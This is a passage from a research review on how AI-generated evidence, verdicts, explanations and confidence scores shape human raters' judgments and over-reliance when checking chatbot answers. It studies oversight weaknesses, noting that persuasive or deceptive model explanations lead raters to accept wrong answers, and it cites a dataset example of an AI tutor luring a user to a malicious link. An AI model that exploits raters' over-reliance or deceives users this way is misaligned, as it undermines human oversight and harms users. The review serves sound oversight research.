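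The effect has replicated poorly. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave results like the original, two went in the opposite direction and four showed no effect. An earlier attempt by the Many Labs 2 project, listed in FORRT's catalogue of replications under *Choosing versus rejecting*, found a small effect in the opposite direction.

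*Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, a reply to Chandrashekar and colleagues, argues that several features had changed from good to bad, or the reverse, since 1993. With updated features, the original pattern returned in full. The objection is fair because the prediction depends on which features people like. But that dependence also makes the theory harder to test and to apply to chatbot answers, where raters may disagree about whether a joke or a long list is a merit. A developer can check for the effect by asking one random half of the raters which answer they would choose and the other half which they would reject, then seeing whether the shares choosing and rejecting the same answer add up to 100%.

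### Judging side by side or one at a time

Asking raters to compare two outputs favours certain differences, because raters see both outputs. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, while students who saw only one tended to offer more for the intact one. Taken alone, the difference between the groups that saw only one dictionary could be chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two ways of judging was highly significant.

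Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Comparison helps people judge the number of entries, so they give it more weight. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports a similar reversal when 112 students proposed salaries for programmers. Judged side by side, an experienced candidate with mediocre grades received an average proposal of $33,200, and a less experienced one with excellent grades received $31,200. Judged separately, the experienced candidate received $26,800 and the less experienced one $32,700.

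In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced CD players that differed in sound distortion and in how many discs they held. Half the students also learned the usual range of distortion, from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst).

| Information about distortion | How students judged | 0.003% distortion, 5 discs | 0.01% distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
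| None | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Usual range | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Usual range | Separately | $222 | $177 |

People who saw one player without the range valued it mainly for its disc capacity. Those who were given the range valued the clearer player more highly, as did people who saw both players. The range took only one sentence to state and didn't recommend either player, which makes it one of the more promising kinds of hint in these experiments.

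Explaining only one quality can also shift a judgment. In a study of 98 students, Hsee used two televisions with unexplained ratings for picture clarity and warranty. The television with the clearer picture got higher offers, whether students saw one television or both. When Hsee explained that the warranty rating was a number of months but left the clarity rating unexplained, students who saw one television tended to offer more for the longer warranty, while those who saw both still preferred the clearer picture. In a chatbot comparison, explaining what a readability score means but not what an accuracy score means could similarly lead raters to favour readability.

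Side-by-side judgment is sometimes clearly better. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, describe their replication as mostly successful. According to a summary for a SIPS conference session, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the replication had 403 participants, and the mistake in separate judgments appeared in all three studies listed, with effects between 0.32 and 0.99 standard deviations. Support was weaker for the correction in side-by-side judgments, although that seems the more obvious result.

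It is harder to say which judgment about the dictionaries is right. The larger one is better for looking up obscure composers, but someone buying a gift might reasonably prefer the intact one. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) concludes that the experiments don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable.

### Small differences that look large

*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) bears most directly on a rater who is told of a small difference. Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus and to rate how happy they would be, from 1 to 9. One group compared four sales figures, while each of the other groups saw only one.

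| Copies sold | Compared all four | Saw only this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

People who compared the figures expected 240 sales to make them 5.2 points happier than 80. When separate groups each saw one figure, the difference was only 0.7 points. Hsee and Zhang call this overestimate distinction bias. It didn't occur between no sales and 80, where people who compared the figures, if anything, underestimated the difference. Hsee and Zhang propose that comparison exaggerates differences of degree, but not differences of kind, such as success against failure.

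Another experiment, with 243 students in China, used real experiences. Some students chose between recalling a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate, both for themselves and for other people. Other students were given one combination without knowing about the other. Those who recalled a success were much happier than those who recalled a failure (2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4), and the size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it.

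In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments and reproduced the poem result. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, however, records the overall outcome as mixed.

Suppose both Moon answers now give the right year, and a hint tells the rater that A contains nine facts and B eight. A user will read only one answer and is unlikely to care whether it has eight facts or nine, but a rater who sees both counts may prefer A because it has one more. Distinction bias is less of a concern when a hint points out a wrong year, because that is a difference of kind rather than degree.

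But the user's satisfaction isn't always the right standard. Someone who reads only that the landing was in 1968 may be content because they don't know the date is wrong. A comparison can expose a fault that someone who sees only one option would miss or misjudge, as with the broken dishes. So distinction bias is a better argument against hints about length, warmth or the number of examples than against hints about errors.

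Showing raters a small difference can be especially harmful when developers reduce each label to A or B. If 90% of raters pick A because they are shown that it has nine facts and B has eight, the fitted reward gap is about 2.2, the same as if 90% had picked A because B contained a dangerous mistake. Training would then push the chatbot strongly towards adding facts. Letting raters record a tie or a slight preference would help if the developer keeps those answers for training.

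A developer could also tell raters how much answers usually vary. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate an applicant from one exam score. With no information about the exam, students gave a score of 1,400 an average rating of 5.84 out of 10 and a score of 1,100 an average of 5.13. When students knew that these were the best and worst possible scores, the averages were 8.30 and 3.04. By the same reasoning, the difference between eight facts and nine should seem trivial to a rater who knows that answers to this question contain between five and thirty, but important to one who believes they contain only eight or nine. Experienced raters may not need this information. When Hsee and Zhang replaced book sales with course grades, which students know well, comparing the options no longer changed how people rated them.

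None of these psychology experiments pointed out a difference between options that people could already see side by side. People who saw both options preferred the same one with or without the background about CD players and televisions, but that background didn't compare the two. So the experiments can't show how much further an explicit "9 against 8" would change the judgment of a rater who has both answers on the screen. The route experiments come closer to testing this, since everyone could see both routes and the printed numbers still changed the labels.

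## Evidence, reasoning or verdict in a fact-checking assistant

In the route experiments, everyone had learned the rules, so a printed score added little that they couldn't have worked out themselves. People checking a chatbot's facts often don't know the answer and have to look it up. An AI can search for them and show only the evidence it finds, or it can add its reasoning and conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed different parts of one assistant's output to separate groups of raters.

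### The task and the ten groups

Each rater saw a question someone had asked Google's chatbot and the chatbot's answer, then judged whether one sentence from the answer was accurate. In a typical case, the question is why some lakes are green, and the sentence describes phosphorus and nitrogen as fertilizers for algae. The reference label was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers. Raters in every group could also search the web, so the fact-checking assistant mainly saved them work.

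The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained for this task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that reached that verdict. For example, if 20 of the 33 remaining runs produced a verdict of inaccurate, the confidence was 61%.

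Suppose the sentence is "The Apollo 11 astronauts spent three days on the Moon." The parts might look like this:

| Part | What the rater might see |
|---|---|
| Search results | The search terms, with links and a short extract from each page |
| Quoted evidence | "The lunar module spent 21 hours and 36 minutes on the surface." |
| Reasoning | "The source gives less than a day, which contradicts the claim." |
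| Verdict | "Inaccurate" |
| Confidence | "Low (61%)" |

One group worked unaided, another saw only the search results, and a third saw the search results and the quoted evidence. Six more groups saw different combinations of the reasoning (always with the evidence), the verdict and the confidence score, ranging from the verdict alone to the full output. The tenth group saw two outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

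Each participant was in only one of the ten groups, which averaged 72 people. All the aided groups read warnings that the assistant could be misleading.

### An assistant less accurate than its users

The full collection had 1,918 sentences, and the AI's verdict was right on 87.7% of them. In a first round without any help, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote 80.6%. People could therefore improve on the AI's verdicts only where it was unusually weak. Jain and colleagues looked for a level of AI confidence below which people did better, and settled on 62%. That left 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the first round's majority vote 71.3%.

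The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they then used to measure the benefit, so the 11-point gap may somewhat overstate people's advantage. But that advantage wasn't just an accident of the first round, since individual unaided raters in the ten-group experiment scored 67.3% on the same 280 sentences, still well ahead of the AI.

This makes the set a hard test for any hint that includes a verdict. A rater who adopted every verdict would fall from 67.3% to 60.5%.

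### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
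| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy. One caption in the study gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but the appendices give 67.3%, and only 67.3% fits the rest of its row.

Quoted evidence raised accuracy by six points, the only significant gain over unaided raters (p = 0.023). But the study tested nine kinds of help, so chance alone could produce at least one p-value that low up to about one time in five. The evidence group also wasn't significantly more accurate than the group that saw the reasoning and verdict as well.

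The results are clearer when split by whether the AI was right. On sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict over-relied on it, giving over a quarter fewer correct answers than unaided raters gave on the same sentences (p < 0.001).

Raters who also saw the AI's confidence score scored 84% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they again did significantly worse than unaided raters, even though the screen labeled the AI's confidence as low on every one of these sentences.

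A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also did significant harm when it was wrong (p = 0.042). A verdict alone did not, but that isn't good evidence that it is safe. Raters who saw a wrong verdict alone still did somewhat worse than unaided raters, and the smallest p-value among the conditions without significant harm was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Evidence made raters better at siding with the AI only when it was right, while adding its reasoning and verdict made them side with it more often whether it was right or wrong. A sentence is either accurate or not, so raters who are wrong when the AI is wrong have nearly always given the AI's answer. Unaided raters gave the same answer as the AI on 71% of the sentences it got right and about 39% of those it got wrong, a gap of some 33 points. With evidence, the figures were 79% and 36%, a gap of 43 points. With the reasoning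 and verdict as well, they were 86% and 55%, a gap of 31 points, so these raters were no more selective than unaided ones.

All the kinds of help slowed raters down. Search results alone took the longest to use and produced no significant gain, so extra time doesn't explain why the evidence helped. More likely, it helped because the assistant had already picked out the useful quotes.

### Good evidence behind a wrong verdict

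That selection is also a hint, and it could mislead raters if it is biased. The experiment provides little evidence about this because Jain and colleagues classified the AI as right or wrong by its final verdict, a limitation they acknowledge. In the Moon example, the assistant might quote the page that gives 21 hours and 36 minutes, then confuse time on the surface with the length of the mission and call the sentence accurate. A rater who saw only the quote could easily notice that the sentence is wrong. Jain and colleagues would count this as a case where the AI was wrong, even though its evidence was sound.

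The score of 64.0% therefore doesn't show that raters can resist misleading evidence. Some of the evidence behind the wrong verdicts was probably good, and no group received deliberately one-sided quotes. A stricter test would have someone check the quotes for each sentence and compare raters who saw good evidence with raters who saw poor evidence.

The choice of sentences also favours evidence over verdicts, because the AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences but on about 92% of the remaining ones. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored 6.7 points higher than those who saw only evidence when the AI was right, and about 19 points lower when it was wrong. If those differences held for other sentences, showing the reasoning and verdict would produce better labels wherever the AI was right more than 19 / (6.7 + 19), or about 74%, of the time. An assistant built on a current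 model would be right more often, which would make verdicts look better on average.

The researchers did find that some of the fuller displays beat evidence at higher confidence levels. But at those levels the AI alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to ask people.

Judging one sentence is also simpler than comparing two answers, where the rater has to weigh an error against everything else in both. If the assistant found evidence about only one answer, it could draw the rater's attention away from mistakes in the other.

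### Opposed outputs and bonuses

Raters shown two opposed outputs scored lowest, though not significantly below unaided raters. Seeing both sides prevented the over-reliance that a single output caused, but it also removed the benefit when the AI was right, which suggests that many people ignored the material. The display had twice as much text as any other, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue a side. Opposed arguments have worked better in experiments where the AI had information that the rater lacked.

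Paying for accuracy didn't help much either. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with new people and offered an extra hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% of their judgments right. Unaided raters scored 68.9% and raters with evidence scored 72.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Since these raters had a good reason to be careful, carelessness doesn't fully explain over-reliance.

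### After practice

The researchers later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience with this task and similar ones. Each of four groups had about 470 people. Unaided raters now scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full output lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004), while the same output without the confidence score had no significant effect.

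Practised raters had perhaps learned to find good sources themselves, so the assistant's quotes would have added little. The AI hadn't improved in the meantime, so unaided raters' lead over it had doubled from about 7 points to 14. When raters are that far ahead, a correct verdict from the AI often confirms an answer they would have given anyway, and a wrong verdict can overturn more correct answers.

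The round doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because weaker raters may have dropped out and some people took part in more than one group. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a hint on newcomers can't assume it will still help the raters who stay.

The effect of practice also matters for the study's main result. Jain and colleagues combined AI and human judgments, using the AI's verdict on the sentences where its confidence was above 62% and people's majority vote on the other 280.

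| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters, first round | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, separate round | 91.3% |
| Unaided raters, after practice | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence, after practice | 90.5% |
| Raters with the full output, after practice | 88.9% |

The combination with evidence beat the AI alone by 3.6 points and the combination with unaided newcomers by 2.0. But its 91.3% comes from an extra round open to everyone who had taken part before. Practised raters reached 90.3% without help and with fewer votes per sentence, so much of the apparent gain from evidence could come from experience. The case for combining people with the AI is stronger, since every combination in the table did better than the AI alone.

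Evidence also didn't lead all the raters to the same mistakes, which a shared hint can do. In the extra round, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%.

### Two follow-ups on other tasks

Rishub Jain also led two follow-ups in 2026 that tried other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks. Neither tested evidence without a suggested answer, so the result for evidence still comes from one task and one assistant.

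*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, drew questions from nine datasets covering reading comprehension, expert knowledge, factual search and spotting deceptive AI behaviour. On the eight datasets used to test combinations of human and AI judgments, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority vote 49.9%. The best combination was right 69.3% of the time, but the study was far too small to confirm this gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone.

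On questions where the AI had low confidence, they also showed raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The raters' accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

| | Unaided | With two suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The rise in the second row could be chance. Xu and colleagues see over-reliance in these results, partly because people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time even when it was wrong. But people did no worse on those questions than they had without help. They had been right less than a fifth of the time, so a wrong suggestion couldn't lower their accuracy much.

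A closer look at individual questions indicated that raters used suggestions well when they could check them easily. For example, when they saw a suggested answer to a question about a long story, they knew which passage to reread. On tedious logic puzzles, some raters seemed to rely on a wrong suggestion instead of doing the careful work they would otherwise have done. In several cases where the right answer was listed second, raters seemed to settle on the first answer and discount the other.

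A different kind of help divided each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer only those where the AI was unsure. It failed on all 17 deception questions. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The software turned this into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. DxHF, the interface that splits answers into claims, could fail similarly if the important fault lies in an answer as a whole.

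In the second, larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. (Its first author is not the Shi who led the DxHF study.) One kind of help listed up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. The other divided the task into sub-questions and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. The table shows how often the most common answer among three raters was right on items that the AI got wrong when answering separately.

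| Kind of help | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Sub-questions (from Google's Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Aided raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, but they did better where the AI was right. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with sub-questions, and these figures alone don't show the drop in corrections.

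Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned people to the groups at random, so they don't claim that the help caused the change. On two of the datasets, the assistants also had no web search, but the AI answers used for comparison were produced with it. Raters there may have seen output that differed from the answers used to decide whether the AI was wrong.

One of the eight datasets consists of 800 pairs of chatbot replies to compare. The reference label is the reply chosen by the person who had the original conversation. On the 412 pairs set aside for testing, groups of three raters matched that choice 46.1% of the time unaided, 50.2% with candidate answers and 44.7% with sub-questions. None of these rates is clearly different from guessing. Raters didn't see the earlier conversation, so they often lacked the information to tell which reply suited the person better.

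One pair of replies shows how such help can steer a choice. A user had asked whether music has harmful effects on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but A ended by asking about a film the user had watched, while B had a generic introduction and conclusion. The original user preferred A, as did all three unaided raters. In its sub-questions, the AI noted that the user's message didn't mention a film and called A's closing question irrelevant. All three raters who saw these sub-questions chose B, as did all three who saw candidate answers.

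The researchers picked this pair because everyone switched, so it doesn't show how often that happens. It also doesn't prove that the aided raters reasoned badly, since the AI had correctly described a difference between the replies and B was a defensible choice without the earlier conversation. But the user may well have mentioned the film earlier. If so, the help led to a confident objection to A because no one had seen that part of the conversation.

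In another pair, a user worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. The AI's first sub-question was which reply was more empathetic and validating, which favoured B. In another sub-question, the AI found that the replies shared most of their text, but it gave this no weight in its conclusion. All three unaided raters chose A, which the original user had also preferred, while all three raters who saw the sub-questions chose B. As with a rubric, the choice of questions gave one quality extra weight before anyone compared the replies.

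## Explanations and over-reliance in decision support

An AI can give reasons for the answer it recommends, in the hope that people will notice bad reasons and reject the advice. Researchers who study decision support, meaning tools that help people choose, have tested this on tasks such as pricing cars and screening proposals. Most of these tasks have two possible answers, like a comparison query, and the AI recommends one of them.

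### Four kinds of advice about used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with photographs, specifications such as mileage, and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts supplied the reference labels. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

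GPT-5.1 had judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together. One group of 60 people saw only the overall judgment. The other groups also saw the two partial judgments, a written explanation, or both.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
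| Overall and partial advice | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall and partial advice, all explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues report shares of all decisions, and some of the rates for following advice are calculated from those shares. They call the last column appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. With only two possible answers, that is the same as accuracy.

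Someone who followed all of the AI's advice would have scored 75%, more than any group did. Every group worked with the AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors people would have made without it.

### Two ways accuracy can rise

Between the first and last rows, people became 9.6 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 8.4 points more likely to follow wrong advice. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, following more of the right advice raised their accuracy by 7.2 points, while following more of the wrong advice lowered it by 2.1. The gap between the two rates, a simple measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, rose only from 11.6 to 12.8 points.

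If people had become better at telling right advice from wrong, they could have reached the same 66.9% without following the advice more often overall. They would have followed right advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 46% of the time.

Most of the gain could have come from people rejecting advice less often, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. The group with only overall advice rejected it in 35.1% of decisions, and more than two thirds of those rejections were mistakes. The group with everything rejected the advice about 26% less often. If the first group had given up 26% of its rejections at random, it would have avoided 6.3 percentage points of mistakes and lost 2.9 points of good corrections, raising its accuracy to 65.3%. The remaining 1.6 points of the gain are well within what chance could produce with groups of 60.

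In general, if people give up a share s of their rejections at random, then

change in accuracy = s × (AI's accuracy − people's accuracy before the change)

Here that is 0.26 × (75 − 61.8), or about 3.5 points. If people had started at 80%, the same change in behaviour would have lowered their accuracy by 1.3 points. An interface that makes advice more persuasive therefore looks good in a test where the AI is more accurate than unaided people and bad in a test where it is less accurate, as it was on the hard sentences in the fact-checking study.

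On listings where the partial judgments agreed with each other, showing them raised the rate of following right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. But the advice was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement did not make it more likely to be right. Both judgments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

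An AI that filled in a rubric for raters could mislead them in this way, since its scores on different criteria might agree only because of a halo effect.

The case against the written explanations is weaker. They raised accuracy by about three points, which was significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test. With an explanation, people followed right advice about five points more often and wrong advice about two points more often, though the second increase could be due to chance. The difference between the two increases could also be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

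In a larger experiment, people who saw explanations followed the AI's predictions more often but were no more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67–76% of the time, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

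Explanations increased how often people followed the AI, most clearly in the neutral style. The extreme style had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. People learned the correct answer after every decision, but twenty rounds of feedback weren't enough to teach them which explanations to distrust.

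### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment whose task is closer to rating written outputs than pricing a car is. MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises, had received 531 proposals for a health competition. The researchers picked 48 at random and asked 228 people to decide which should go on to the next round. Of these, 72 were experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 were students or recent graduates.

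Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, and with its recommendations and written reasons. A proposal had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's staff regarded three as objective, such as whether the project had reached the prototype stage, and two as subjective, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

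| Screeners' agreement with GPT-4 | No AI shown | Recommendation | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 would reject | 38% | About 60% | About 65% |
| GPT-4 would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |

Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without reasons, were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. Screeners who also saw reasons followed GPT-4's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, but reasons made no significant difference when the criteria were objective. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

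Screeners can check an application for a prototype themselves, but nothing in it settles whether the proposal deserves someone's time, so a fluent explanation from GPT-4 can sway that second judgment more. Explanations can sway preference labels about tone or helpfulness in the same way.

GPT-4's severity also depended partly on a threshold the researchers set. For each criterion, it estimated the percentage chance that the proposal would pass, and the researchers counted anything below 75% as a failure. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it because MIT Solve wanted to eliminate more than half of the proposals. Screeners' decisions moved towards the results this threshold produced, and the explanations they read addressed each proposal's merits, not where the threshold should be.

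The researchers also recorded mouse clicks. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen reasons. They may have found mistakes by reading carefully, or they may have already disagreed and clicked around to find support for their view.

Agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show whether the decisions got better. A later analysis of 3,002 decisions, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), found that AI recommendations improved screening decisions with or without reasons, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version that compared screeners' decisions with an expert panel's. In that version, recommendations alone improved decisions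 but recommendations with reasons did not, because screeners rejected more proposals that the panel would have kept. The two versions disagree about whether reasons cancelled the benefit of the AI, but in both, reasons made screeners more compliant without making them more accurate.

### Reasons compared with highlighting

Highlighting might avoid this problem, since it shows readers the relevant text without giving them an argument. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared highlighting with explanations in an experiment with 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific. Participants read what a tutor had said to a student and judged whether it was effective praise, meaning praise that is specific and credits effort, unlike "good job".

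Each person judged 20 responses with each of five displays. GPT-4's verdict was right on 16 of every 20. The highlighting marked the words that GPT-4 classified as meeting the standard for good praise. Averaging the two groups gives these results.

| Display | Accuracy | Same answer as GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71% | 53% |
| Verdict | 72% | 71% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 73% | 72% |
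| Verdict and text reasons | 74% | 77% |
| Verdict, highlighting and text reasons | 75% | 78% |

People who saw only GPT-4's verdict agreed with it on 71% of the responses it got wrong. People made the same mistake unaided on more than half of those responses, so the verdict misled them on about 18%. Adding text reasons statistically significantly increased over-reliance further, but adding highlighting did not. Text reasons also reduced under-reliance, so accuracy stayed much the same.

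Chen and colleagues always showed highlighting together with a verdict, and the verdict caused most of the harm. Their experiment therefore can't show the effect of highlighting alone, which is how DxHF uses it. The highlighting may also have misled people less because of the kind of mistakes GPT-4 made. In each set, three of its four mistakes were to judge good praise ineffective, and it may have had little to highlight in those cases. Highlighting that marked faults might have misled people more.

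People took about six or seven seconds per response when they saw only the verdict, and ten to thirteen when they also saw highlighting, reasons or both.

With AI help, but not without it, non-tutors were more accurate than tutors because they followed GPT-4 more. They also over-relied on it more. As in the car study, the AI was right often enough that people who deferred to it did better. Experts seem to have an advantage in other settings. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

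### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

The recent experiments repeat a result that surprised researchers in 2021. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks on which people and an AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was positive. If each could catch the other's mistakes, the two together should do better than either alone. People improved with AI help, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

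Those explanations were simple by current standards. Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any claim. In a 2023 study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers fact-check claims with either search results or a model's explanation. The explanations were faster to use and led to similar accuracy overall, so they would seem the better choice on those two measures alone, but people relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

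Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A model that helps raters compare two outputs could have a similar effect without being deceptive, because training may have rewarded it for sounding persuasive.

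Confidence scores may mislead people less than written explanations do. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when they read its explanation, and 37.5% when they saw only its confidence. However, the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). In the fact-checking study, people still followed wrong verdicts when the confidence score was low.

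### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that these results arise because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, not because they are simply biased towards machines. On this account, many explanations fail because reading them properly takes as much work as doing the task, so people skip the work and accept the answer.

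Five studies with a total of 731 people used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze. Solving a large maze from scratch takes effort, but if the AI also draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs through a wall. On hard mazes, these explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were harder to read worked less well, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

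A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Checking is worthwhile for the person when

chance the AI is wrong × chance a check catches the error × value of a right answer > cost of checking

Suppose that checking an AI's advice catches 80% of its errors and never leads a rater to reject good advice, and that a right answer is worth £1 to the rater. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, a check is worth 20p, or one minute to someone who values their time at £12 an hour. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, a check is worth 4p, or 12 seconds. Raters therefore have less reason to look for errors when the AI is more accurate.

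When two answers are long, a rater can quickly confirm the reason given for a verdict and still not know whether the verdict is right. Suppose each Moon answer has 800 words and an explanation reads "B is better, because A has the wrong year." The rater can look up the year in 15 seconds, but B might contain a worse mistake in its last paragraph. Ruling that out means reading both answers, which takes about seven minutes at an ordinary reading speed and is most of the original task.

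A route through a maze proves that the exit is right if no walls cross it. An explanation of a comparison proves its conclusion only if one fact decides the matter, as when one program runs and the other crashes, or when the user asked for 100 words and one answer has 400. In other cases, the explanation makes one part of the judgment easier to check and leaves the rest as hard as before. A rater who checks that part and skips the rest will give the named flaw too much weight.

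Raters of chatbot answers also have weaker incentives to check than participants in the maze studies did. Nobody tells them which label was right, and on questions of taste nobody could. Developers who pay a fixed amount per comparison reward speed. By the formula above, a rater who is paid this way and gets no feedback has almost no financial reason to check anything.

The proposal experiment fits this account, since reasons had their largest effect on the criteria that screeners couldn't easily check. The car study also fits, since its explanations described how GPT-5.1 had reached its opinion but gave no new evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues cite a similar argument by Fok and Weld, that explanations are useful when they let people verify an answer.

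Other results fit this account less well. The bonus in the fact-checking study didn't stop raters from following wrong verdicts, though it required 80% accuracy, which some may have thought they couldn't achieve. In the tutoring study, people spent several extra seconds on each set of reasons and over-relied more. They were clearly willing to make some effort, but reading the AI's argument isn't the same as checking it. The account explains why people skip checks that seem to take little effort better than why a plausible argument persuades people who have read it.

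### Judging before seeing the advice

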